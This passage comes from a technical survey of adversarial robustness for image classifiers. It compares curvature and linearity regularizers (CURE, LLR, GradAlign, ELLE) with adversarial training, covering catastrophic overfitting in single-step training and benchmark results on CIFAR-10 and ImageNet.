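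Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) provide a closer comparison in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, because they trained networks themselves with both methods on the same architectures. They replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation. Their strongest attack tried every wrong class as a target and reduced the accuracy of a WRN-28-8 to 45.4% with CURE and 48.8% with adversarial training. On a deeper network, the figures were 45.5% and 49.8%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of published models to 37.6% with CURE and 44.5% with adversarial training. Qin and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy of their own versions largely to the learning-rate schedule.

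The size of the gap depended on the attack. Under the weakest attack, the adversarially trained WRN-28-8 was eight points ahead of the CURE network. Under the strongest, it lost another eight points, while the CURE network lost three. This comparison isn't fully independent, since Alhussein Fawzi helped develop CURE and co-authored the paper that reports the comparison. That paper introduced LLR, a competing method that penalizes departures from local linearity.

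In these later tests, CURE's robust accuracy was three to seven points below that of adversarial training, or 84% to 93% of it. This is still a substantial gain over normal training, which leaves almost no robust accuracy at this budget.

### Whether lower curvature is the cause

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature causes the robustness of adversarially trained networks. However, CURE also makes the gradient smaller, which increases the distance in the formula even if curvature stays the same. Srinivas and colleagues compared CURE with a penalty on the gradient norm alone, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 attacked with PGD in ℓ2.

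| Training | Gradient norm | C | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Training with the gradient penalty gave the same gradient norm as CURE and nearly the same robust accuracy. An architecture built for low curvature reduced C to 70 but slightly increased the gradient norm, and its accuracy at a budget of 0.1 was only 39.7%. Most of CURE's benefit at these distances therefore seems to come from smaller gradients.

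Lower curvature did help once the gradient was small. Adding the gradient penalty to the low-curvature architecture gave 63.4% at a budget of 0.1 and 42.7% at 0.2, which are 2.3 and 4.6 points higher than with the gradient penalty alone. The benefit should increase with distance, since the curvature term in the formula is proportional to s² and the gradient term to s. The CIFAR-10 tests allowed much larger perturbations, up to an ℓ2 length of 1.7, so curvature may have mattered more there.

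### Too linear or not linear enough

CURE appears to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their result as evidence that being closer to linear makes a network more robust.

The two claims concern different terms of the same formula. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument is about the slope term, g, because many small changes add up in a linear function. It shows that adversarial examples don't require strong curvature, but it doesn't imply that curvature would make a network more robust. The CURE result is about the curvature term, ν. For a given slope, upward curvature makes the loss rise faster and brings the boundary closer. A robust network therefore needs a small slope that stays small as the image changes.

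The sign of the curvature matters too. Suppose a loss in one dimension has an initial slope of 1 and must rise by 1 to reach the threshold. If the loss is linear, it reaches the threshold at a distance of 1. With a constant second derivative of 4, it gets there at 0.5. With a constant second derivative of −0.5, it flattens out and gets there only at 2. A nonlinear function can therefore be more or less robust than a linear one with the same initial slope, so both sides could find supporting examples.

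The attacks on the original ResNet-18 also support part of each claim. A single linearization was enough for the fast gradient sign method to reduce accuracy to 38% with a budget of only 4/255. But PGD reduced it to nearly zero, so the loss was far from linear over the same distance.

### Loss curvature and boundary curvature

The results so far concern the loss, while DeepFool's accuracy and the theorems about random noise depend on the logits and the decision boundary. With two classes, we can derive the relation exactly. Let f be the logit of the correct class minus the other logit, and p the probability of the correct class. The log loss is ℓ = log(1 + e^(−f)), and differentiating it twice gives

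∇ℓ = −(1 − p)∇f,

H_ℓ = p(1 − p)∇f∇fᵀ − (1 − p)H_f,

where H_ℓ and H_f are the Hessians of the loss and of f. The first term of H_ℓ comes from the log loss and acts only along the gradient, which is the direction across the boundary. The second contains the curvature of the logits.

For a unit vector u parallel to the boundary, u·∇f = 0 and the first term disappears. Dividing by the gradient's norm then gives

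uᵀH_ℓu / ‖∇ℓ‖ = −uᵀH_fu / ‖∇f‖ = −κ(u).

At a boundary point, the normalized curvature of the loss along the boundary therefore equals the boundary's curvature with the opposite sign. Across the boundary, the first term adds p‖∇f‖, which is unrelated to the boundary's shape.

For a linear classifier, this added term is the only term, so C = p‖w‖ even though the boundary is flat. Multiplying the logits by ten leaves the boundary unchanged but multiplies C by at least ten. Normalized curvature therefore depends on the scale of the logits, though not on the scale of the loss. This also explains why a gradient penalty can reduce normalized curvature. Srinivas and colleagues give a similar explanation by splitting the Hessian in the same way for any number of classes.

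The term can be large enough to account for all the figures from the SuperDeepFool paper. If an image is 0.09 from a flat boundary and its class has a probability of 99.9%, C is about 74. At a distance of 0.73 and a probability of 96%, C is 4.3, and at 1.01 and 87%, it is 1.7. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues don't report these probabilities, and their networks have ten classes, so this is only a possible explanation. But it means the fall in C alone doesn't show that the boundary became flatter.

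Because z points roughly along the gradient, CURE's penalty also mainly discourages the gradient from changing in length or direction as the image approaches the boundary. This should make DeepFool more accurate, since a turning gradient causes its sideways drift. But if z is exactly parallel to the gradient, the penalty doesn't include uᵀH_fu, which determines how the boundary bends. A network could therefore have a low penalty and still have a curved boundary. Training could also flatten the boundary while steeper logits make the loss more curved.

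Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues have some evidence about the boundary itself. Before and after fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 and SVHN classifiers with DeepFool, they plotted slices spanned by the perpendicular to the boundary and a random direction. After fine-tuning, the boundaries were further from the images and looked flatter, though these slices, like the earlier ones along random directions, could miss a few sharp bends. For the CURE networks, they plotted the loss instead and compared its Hessian eigenvalues with those of the adversarially fine-tuned network. The eigenvalues were very similar, but they describe the curvature of the loss around the images, not the curvature of the boundary.

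## LLR: penalizing departures from local linearity

CURE flattens the loss by comparing two gradients, one at the image and one a fixed distance away. The local linearity regularizer (LLR) of Qin and colleagues searches all permitted perturbations for the one where the linearization of the loss has the largest error, and trains the network to reduce that error. This search resembles an attack, which places LLR between CURE and adversarial training.

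### When the training attack is too weak

Adversarial training usually finds its examples with PGD, and the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of PGD steps. To find out how few steps are enough, Qin and colleagues trained five WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They then tested each network with a strong attack that tried every wrong class as a target.

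| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

Training with one or two attack steps gave no robustness, while four steps gave nearly as much as sixteen. Training lowers the loss only at the points that the short attack reaches. In the networks trained with one or two steps, the loss became so irregular around the images that a few gradient steps no longer led to the points where it was high, which is a form of gradient masking.

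### The local linearity error

Let ℓ(x) be the training loss at an image x, and let δ be a change to the image with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The linearization predicts a loss of ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x) at x + δ, so its error is

e(δ) = |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|.

The local linearity error γ(ε, x) is the largest value of e(δ) over all permitted δ. Computing it requires no second derivatives, and it covers the whole region open to the attacker, whereas the Hessian describes the loss at a single point. If the Hessian's norm is at most ν throughout the region, γ is at most ½νnε², because every permitted δ has ℓ2 norm at most ε√n. For CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, this bound is about 1.5ν.

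Finding the exact maximum is hard, so Qin and colleagues estimated γ with 50 steps of PGD, which can only underestimate it. Even so, γ was around 10 for the networks trained with one or two steps and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. An error of 10 is very large for this loss, since a loss of 10 means the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.005%.

### Why a small error limits the damage

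The change in the loss consists of the part that the linearization predicts and a remainder:

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)].

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the absolute value of the bracket is e(δ), which is at most γ(ε, x). For every permitted δ, therefore,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The first term on the right is at most ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, which it reaches when every pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss. So the loss can't exceed ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ(ε, x) anywhere in the region. If this total is below log 2 ≈ 0.69, the correct class keeps a probability above 50% and no permitted change can alter the label. This would prove robustness if γ were known exactly, but an estimate from PGD isn't enough.

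For example, suppose an image has one pixel, which may change by up to 1 in either direction, and the loss is

ℓ(x + δ) = 0.2 + 0.1δ + 2 sin²(πδ).

The slope at δ = 0 is 0.1, so the fast gradient sign method moves to δ = 1. The loss there is 0.3, as the linearization predicts, and the correct class still has a probability of 74%, so the attack fails. But at δ = 0.5 the loss is 2.25 and the probability is only 11%. The linearization error is 2 sin²(πδ), which has a maximum of 2, so γ = 2. At δ = 0.5 the bound allows the loss to increase by 0.05 + 2 = 2.05, which is the actual increase. Without the sine term, γ would be zero, the loss would never exceed 0.3, and a single step would find the worst point.

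The bound can also be much too pessimistic. γ includes harmless deviations, where the loss is below its linearization, so a loss that flattens out away from the image has the same γ as one that steepens by the same amount.

### The objective and its inner search

LLR minimizes the average over the training images of

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*ᵀ∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest linearization error, and λ and μ set the weights of the two penalties. Each update of the network has three stages:

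1. Choose a random starting δ for every image in the batch, with each pixel's change between −ε and ε.
2. Take a few gradient steps that increase e(δ), returning to the permitted region after each one.
3. Use the final δ as δ*, calculate both penalties there and update the weights.

The random start is necessary because the gradient of e(δ), which is ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x) up to sign, is zero at δ = 0. In the one-pixel example, a search that starts at 0.2 climbs towards 0.5, while one that starts at 0 never moves.

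CURE also penalizes this difference of gradients, but measures it at one point, along the sign of the gradient. In the example, the gradient is 0.1 at both δ = 0 and δ = 1, so CURE with a step of 1 would measure no curvature, although the loss rises to eleven times its original value between the two points. LLR uses the same difference to choose the next point in its search. The search makes such a bump harder to miss, but each step requires another backward pass.

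The second penalty measures the slope only along δ*, but bounding the loss throughout the region requires the largest possible slope term, ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. In the example, δ* is 0.5 or −0.5, so the penalty uses 0.05 instead of 0.1. With thousands of pixels, δ* could even be at right angles to the gradient, which would make the penalty zero however steep the loss was.

However, γ itself restricts the slope. This is easiest to derive for a linear classifier with two classes, where f is the correct logit minus the other one and p is the probability of the correct class. The predicted change in the loss is −(1 − p)δᵀ∇f, and the leading term of the linearization error is ½p(1 − p)(δᵀ∇f)². Combining the two gives, for small perturbations,

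|δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2γ(1 − p)/p).

With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the predicted change can't exceed about 0.15. Qin and colleagues prove a looser bound, √(2γ/p), for any number of classes, with γ increased by an error term for the nonlinearity of the logits. Penalizing γ therefore shrinks a classifier's weights even when its boundary is already perfectly flat, so a lower γ, like a lower loss curvature, is not direct evidence of a flatter boundary.

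### How few steps are enough

In adversarial training, a loss surface irregular enough to mislead a short attack lowers the training objective. In LLR, the same irregularity tends to raise the objective, because the linearization is badly wrong at many points where the search might end. As the loss surface becomes more regular, its gradients also guide the search better. Qin and colleagues tested this by training WRN-28-8 networks on CIFAR-10 with one or two steps of the inner search, using only the γ penalty for LLR.

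| Training | Steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| LLR | 1 | 93.0% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| LLR | 2 | 90.5% | 44.5% |

Two-step LLR also gave values of γ on test images similar to those from 20-step adversarial training. The perturbations found for the two-step adversarially trained network looked like random noise, which is often a sign of gradient masking, but those found for the LLR network didn't.

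One step was still far too few, and two didn't give the best results on CIFAR-10. The main WRN-28-8 network used ten steps and both penalties, and reached 51.1% robust accuracy and 86.8% clean accuracy. Compared with the two-step version, it gained 6.6 points in robust accuracy and lost 3.6 in clean accuracy.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Qin and colleagues compared LLR with adversarial training, CURE and TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. They trained all four on the same architectures, using softplus activations because LLR needs a smooth loss. They set the weights to λ = 4 and μ = 3, with a weight of 2 on the ordinary loss, and increased ε from zero to 8/255 over the first 15 epochs.

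The table gives the results for the larger architecture, WRN-40-8, for which LLR used 15 inner steps. The weak attack is PGD with 20 steps. The strong attack takes 200 steps from each of 20 random starts, with the objective of raising any wrong logit above the correct one. The strongest attack repeats this for each wrong class separately.

| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
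|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.3% | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| CURE | 84.5% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| LLR | 86.3% | 56.4% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

Adversarial training was more accurate than LLR under the first two attacks but three points less accurate under the strongest. On WRN-28-8, accuracy under the strongest attack was 51.1% for LLR, 49.5% for TRADES and 48.8% for adversarial training. LLR also beat CURE by six to seven points on both architectures, so the search seems to be worth the extra computation.

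The lead over TRADES is less certain. A published TRADES network (WRN-34-10) kept 52.6% accuracy under the strongest attack, 0.2 points less than the best LLR network. Qin and colleagues accordingly claim only to match the state of the art on CIFAR-10.

"Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" takes the small gap between LLR networks' accuracy under weak and strong attacks as a sign that a more linear loss makes weak attacks more reliable. The WRN-40-8 trained with LLR was 3.6 points less accurate under the strongest attack than under the weakest, while the adversarially trained one was 8.2 points less accurate. But the drop was only 2.5 points for TRADES, which doesn't explicitly penalize nonlinearity.

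DeepFool was much less reliable than these attacks. It left LLR with 65.9% accuracy, adversarial training with 64.3%, TRADES with 63.4% and CURE with 58.7%, about 13 to 16 points more than the strongest attack did. One would expect DeepFool to do better on networks with a nearly linear loss. Qin and colleagues don't specify its norm or settings, and an ℓ2 version would be at a disadvantage in an ℓ∞ test.

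### Results on ImageNet

The largest gains came on ImageNet, where Qin and colleagues trained ResNet-152 networks and tested them on 1,000 images. They compared LLR with adversarial training and with an architecture that adds denoising layers, which they also trained adversarially. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under the strong attack from the CIFAR-10 tests.

| Training | ε | Steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
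|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 4/255 | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| Adversarial, denoising | 4/255 | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| LLR | 4/255 | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| Adversarial, denoising | 16/255 | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| LLR | 16/255 | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

At 4/255, LLR was better on both clean and perturbed images. With 1,000 images, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so LLR's 7.3-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The absolute figures are probably too high, because Qin and colleagues didn't run the attack that tries each wrong class separately. With 1,000 classes, that attack could have taken several days on 50 graphics cards. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of adversarial training more than it reduced LLR's, so running it on these images might not have narrowed the lead.

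At 16/255, all three methods failed, and LLR had by far the lowest clean accuracy. Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large for a sensible test. In one picture of a bobsled, the attack visibly changed the scene by erasing the kerb beside the track and adding faint objects to the white background.

### Where the time saving comes from

Training at 4/255 took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with 30-step adversarial training, both on 128 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. LLR was about five times faster, although it used only two search steps, a fifteenth as many. If an attack step and a weight update take the same time in adversarial training, it needs 31 such units per batch and LLR needs about six. LLR's search steps account for two of these, and the rest include computing the gradient at the original image and updating the weights. The update takes longer in LLR because it has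 to differentiate through that gradient.

This comparison assumes that adversarial training needs all 30 steps. Qin and colleagues argue that effective training on ImageNet often needs many steps, but their CIFAR-10 results show that four steps worked almost as well as sixteen. Their best CIFAR-10 networks used 10 or 15 steps of LLR, so they don't show that LLR saves computation there.

### What each penalty contributes

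Qin and colleagues also trained networks without the slope penalty. The table shows robust accuracy under the strongest attack for the CIFAR-10 network (WRN-28-8) and under the strong attack for ImageNet at 4/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 48.8% | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| LLR, γ only | 84.8% | 49.4% | 71.4% | 41.3% |
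| LLR, both penalties | 86.8% | 51.1% | 72.7% | 47.0% |

With the γ penalty alone, LLR was only slightly ahead of adversarial training on both datasets, and the 1.6-point difference on ImageNet is within sampling error. The slope penalty added 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet, so most of LLR's lead over adversarial training came from limiting the slope. The same seemed to be true of most of CURE's benefit in Srinivas and colleagues' tests. Still, the γ penalty was enough to match adversarial training, and on ImageNet it did so with far fewer steps.

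### The score under AutoAttack

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the LLR WRN-40-8 has a robust accuracy of 52.84% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, almost exactly the 52.81% that Qin and colleagues had reported. Of the 49 defended models in that evaluation, this was the only one whose reported figure AutoAttack didn't lower. AutoAttack's figure is higher by three images out of 10,000 because the original attack used 180 random starts per image and required more computation than AutoAttack.

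The gradient-free Square Attack left an accuracy of 60.0%, seven points more than the best gradient attack, which is further evidence against gradient masking. The evaluation included no LLR network for ImageNet, so it doesn't support the 47% accuracy reported on that dataset. Another adversarially trained ImageNet network fell from 33.4% to 27.6% at the same budget.

### LLR against the current leaders

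In April 2026, the LLR network ranked 69th on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ε = 8/255, which then had no entries dated 2025 or 2026. A WRN-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) ranked first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports higher accuracy under AutoAttack for a Vision Transformer, but Wu, Song and colleagues ran the attack themselves and their network wasn't on the leaderboard.

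| Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLR, WRN-40-8 | None | 86.3% | 52.8% |
| Best ranked entry without added images, WRN-34-20 | None | 86.1% | 58.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | Synthetic | 95.8% | 75.0% |

LLR is about 21 points behind the top entry but only five behind the best one trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. All ten leading entries build on networks trained with at least 20 million synthetic images, and some add a second network or modify one that is already trained. The second-place entry, for example, inserts an extra operation into the leader's network. It scores 75.3% against AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the operation reduced its accuracy to 73.1%.

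The additional images improved robustness substantially in Wu and colleagues' experiments. They used TRADES with ten attack steps and images from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Under a 40-step PGD attack, a smaller transformer was 56.9% accurate when trained only on the original images and 73.8% accurate when 90% of its training images were synthetic. Training a larger transformer for longer also helped, and the network that reached 75.0% accuracy was trained for 10,000 epochs.

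*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) continues this approach, combining adversarial training on up to 50 million synthetic images with features taken from the diffusion model. These methods don't rely on an explicit linearity penalty. Their networks may still have a low γ, since adversarial training with four or more steps already reduced it at the same budget in Qin and colleagues' tests.

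Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to the results of adversarial training and predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with more data and larger networks. They estimate from a small test with people that human accuracy on adversarial images would also level off near 90%, because some perturbations within the budget change what the picture shows.

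## Linearity penalties in single-step training, and low-curvature architectures

CURE and LLR penalize nonlinearity instead of training on adversarial examples. GradAlign and ELLE train on adversarial examples and add a penalty that keeps the loss linear enough for a single gradient step to find those examples. Srinivas and colleagues built low curvature into the layers of the network.

### How single-step training collapses

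Single-step adversarial training perturbs every training image with the fast gradient sign method. If an attack step takes as long as a weight update, each batch takes twice as long as in standard training, compared with eleven times as long for a ten-step attack. But the robustness gained from single-step training can disappear within a few epochs, a failure that Wong, Rice and Kolter named catastrophic overfitting in 2020.

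Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a ResNet-18 through 30 epochs of single-step training on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The collapse happened around epoch 23. The table gives values on test images.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the fast gradient sign method | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
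| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between ∇ℓ(x) and ∇ℓ(x + η), where η changes each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε. A value of 0.05 means a small random change turns the gradient by about 87 degrees.

The fast gradient sign method moves the image to a corner of the permitted region. If the gradient has the same direction throughout the region, that corner has the highest loss. After the collapse, the network classifies the corner correctly, but the loss is high elsewhere in the region, as in the one-pixel example for LLR.

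Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to a single filter in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. During the collapse, this filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Its output was mostly negative on clean images, so most of the ReLU units after it were off. Small random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They found no such filters in deep networks.

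### Why a random start only delays the collapse

Wong, Rice and Kolter had proposed starting the attack from a random point in the permitted region, taking a step of 1.25ε and clipping the result to the budget. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, this raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

The original explanation was that random starts make the training examples more varied. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with ten-step PGD but reduced the variety by moving every perturbation to a corner of the region. This did not lower robust accuracy, which was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD.

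They argue that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. For a step of size α, the mean squared change per pixel is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

With α = 1.25ε this is 0.79ε², so the typical change is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 for a budget of 8/255. The leading term of the linearization error grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so the linear approximation is more accurate for the shorter perturbation. Reducing the ordinary step to 7/255, without randomness, worked just as well. When training was stopped before any collapse, it gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full step. However, training with a shorter step doesn't cover the whole permitted region.

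### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own method, GradAlign, keeps the full step and penalizes changes in the gradient's direction. It minimizes

ℓ(x + δ) + λ[1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))],

where δ is the fast gradient sign perturbation, η is random as before, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

With two classes, the loss gradient points opposite to the gradient of the logit gap f, so the cosine between the loss gradients at two points equals the cosine between the gradients of f there. GradAlign therefore does not penalize the curvature that comes from the log loss, while CURE and LLR do. A linear classifier has a GradAlign penalty of zero, however steep its logits are and however close its boundary is to the images. The penalty can make the attack more accurate, but moving the boundary away requires training on the attacked images.

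The table gives averages over five training runs on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, on 1,000 images.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| Single step, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Single step, GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
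| Two-step PGD | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| Two-step PGD, GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.8% | 61.4% | 29.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets. Training did not fail suddenly even at 32/255, though clean accuracy was down to 23%. At 16/255, two-step PGD collapsed in some runs, and adding GradAlign made it stable.

GradAlign made single-step training about three times slower because, as with CURE, updating the weights requires differentiating through gradients with respect to the pixels (double backpropagation). By the count used above, GradAlign takes six units of computation per batch and two-step PGD takes three. At 8/255, two-step PGD was slightly more robust with about half the computation. The case for GradAlign is much stronger at 16/255, although the comparison did not include five-step PGD, which would take about as much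 computation.

The 48.4% for two-step PGD also conflicts with Qin and colleagues' result that two-step adversarial training gives no robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the difference comes from their learning-rate schedule, which can act like early stopping, and their choice of attack steps. If so, the advantage of two-step LLR over two-step adversarial training depends partly on how well the adversarial training is tuned.

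Under AutoAttack, the networks trained with GradAlign kept 44.5% accuracy at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255. The 16/255 figure is eight points below the PGD result, so PGD greatly overestimated robustness at that budget.

GradAlign's benefit also depended on the dataset. On SVHN at 8/255, single-step training collapsed with and without a random start, while GradAlign reached 42.1% accuracy under PGD and ten-step PGD training reached 52.1%. On ImageNet, single-step training without a random start didn't collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, and GradAlign made almost no difference. Training with a random start did collapse at 6/255, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't repeat the ImageNet runs.

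They also added CURE's penalty to single-step training. Robust accuracy was 47.3% at 8/255 and 25.4% at 16/255, so CURE prevented the collapse too. CURE without adversarial examples had reached only 36.3% on a ResNet-18 at 8/255. The training schedules differed, but the 11-point gap suggests that training on attacked images adds considerable robustness that the penalty alone doesn't provide. A penalty on the gradient norm was enough to prevent the collapse at 8/255, but at 16/255 its results varied widely between runs.

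### ELLE: measuring linearity without gradients

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoided double backpropagation by measuring linearity from loss values alone. For each training image, their method, ELLE, has three stages:

1. Draw two random points x_a and x_b from the permitted region and a random number α between 0 and 1.
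2. Compute the mixture x_c = (1 − α)x_a + αx_b.
3. Add λ[ℓ(x_c) − (1 − α)ℓ(x_a) − αℓ(x_b)]² to the loss on the fast gradient sign example.

If the loss is linear, its value at the mixture is the same mixture of its values at the two points, and the penalty is zero. For a quadratic loss with Hessian H, the expression in brackets is exactly

−½α(1 − α)vᵀHv, where v = x_a − x_b.

The penalty measures curvature using three more forward passes and ordinary backpropagation, without computing a second derivative or a gradient with respect to the pixels. In the one-pixel LLR example, CURE missed the bump between δ = 0 and δ = 1. With these two points and α = 0.5, ELLE compares the loss halfway between them, 2.25, with the average of their losses, 0.25. The penalty before weighting is the squared difference, 4.

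Random points are a weak test of curvature that is confined to a few directions. The squared component of v along any one direction averages 2ε²/3. A fast gradient sign perturbation on CIFAR-10 at 60 degrees to that direction has a squared component of 768ε², over a thousand times as much. This may be one reason ELLE needs a large weight, such as the λ = 5,000 Abad Rocamora and colleagues used in one experiment.

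The linearity error jumped when single-step training collapsed, so it also works as a warning signal. An adaptive version, ELLE-A, starts with λ = 0, raises λ to its maximum whenever the error is more than two standard deviations above its average so far, and then lets λ decay. This improved robust accuracy at 8/255.

### ELLE against GradAlign

A full CIFAR-10 training run on the same graphics card took 5.1 minutes with single-step training, 6.3 with ELLE and 15.9 with GradAlign. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. The LLR entry is a variant that needs less computation because it measures the linearization error at one random point instead of searching for the worst one.

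| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR, random point | 75.0% | 42.2% | 42.8% | 16.9% |
| CURE | 77.7% | 43.6% | 52.5% | 18.3% |
| GradAlign | 80.5% | 44.7% | 44.4% | 17.5% |
| ELLE | 80.1% | 42.8% | 59.7% | 18.3% |
| ELLE-A | 79.8% | 44.3% | 59.2% | 18.0% |
| Ten-step PGD | 79.1% | 47.0% | 59.6% | 24.8% |

ELLE-A roughly matched GradAlign at 8/255 and took 40% as long. At 16/255, ELLE appears better, especially on clean images, but GradAlign's clean accuracy varied by 15 points between runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported 58.5% clean accuracy and 20.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for GradAlign at this budget, making it more robust than ELLE. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say GradAlign should match ELLE-A at large budgets, but they couldn't find settings that did. Their results are therefore stronger evidence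 of ELLE's speed and ease of tuning than of a gain in robustness.

N-FGSM, which has no linearity penalty, did better than both of them in the same tests. It adds random noise of up to 2ε to the image before the attack step, and it kept 20.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255. ELLE's advantage appeared with larger budgets and longer training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs with each method and tested it with 20-step PGD. N-FGSM led by 41.9% to 39.4% at 8/255, but ELLE led by 18.8% to 13.8% at 16/255. At 26/255, N-FGSM collapsed to zero while ELLE kept 14.3%. The researchers use the term "delayed catastrophic overfitting" for a collapse that appears only with a larger budget or longer training.

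Combining the two methods helps protect against collapse but can reduce accuracy. On ImageNet at 2/255, where training did not collapse, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM lowered robust accuracy from 44.5% to 42.2%. At 8/255, it raised robust accuracy from 13.3% to 14.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 43.3% to 38.0%. ELLE also uses more memory than GradAlign because it evaluates three additional points per image instead of one.

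*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured ELLE's linear approximation error on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The error was about a hundred times smaller for an adversarially trained network and for one trained with a gradient penalty than for a standard network, and it was lowest for the adversarially trained one. Part of that reduction could come from smaller slopes, since ELLE's measure, unlike GradAlign's, shrinks when the whole loss is scaled down.

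### Whether preventing the collapse requires linearity

N-FGSM avoids the collapse, at least for some budgets, without enforcing linearity directly. Its noise could still work by helping to preserve linearity. But *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports experiments on a simple network in which high local linearity seemed sufficient but not necessary to prevent the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the network's weights instead.

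Recent methods tend to change the attack or look for warning signs that take less compute to measure. *SORA* (2026), which proposes second-order attacks for fast adversarial training, groups earlier remedies by strategy, including randomizing the attack and adapting its step size. Some methods combine strategies. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022), for example, pairs a penalty on the linearization error with a scaled attack step.

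*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. Checking for this warning sign takes almost no computation. A regularizer that discourages such examples prevented the collapse with negligible extra computation. The warning sign is compatible with the explanation based on linearity. The linearization always predicts that the step will raise the loss by ε‖∇ℓ‖₁, so its error on these images must exceed that amount.

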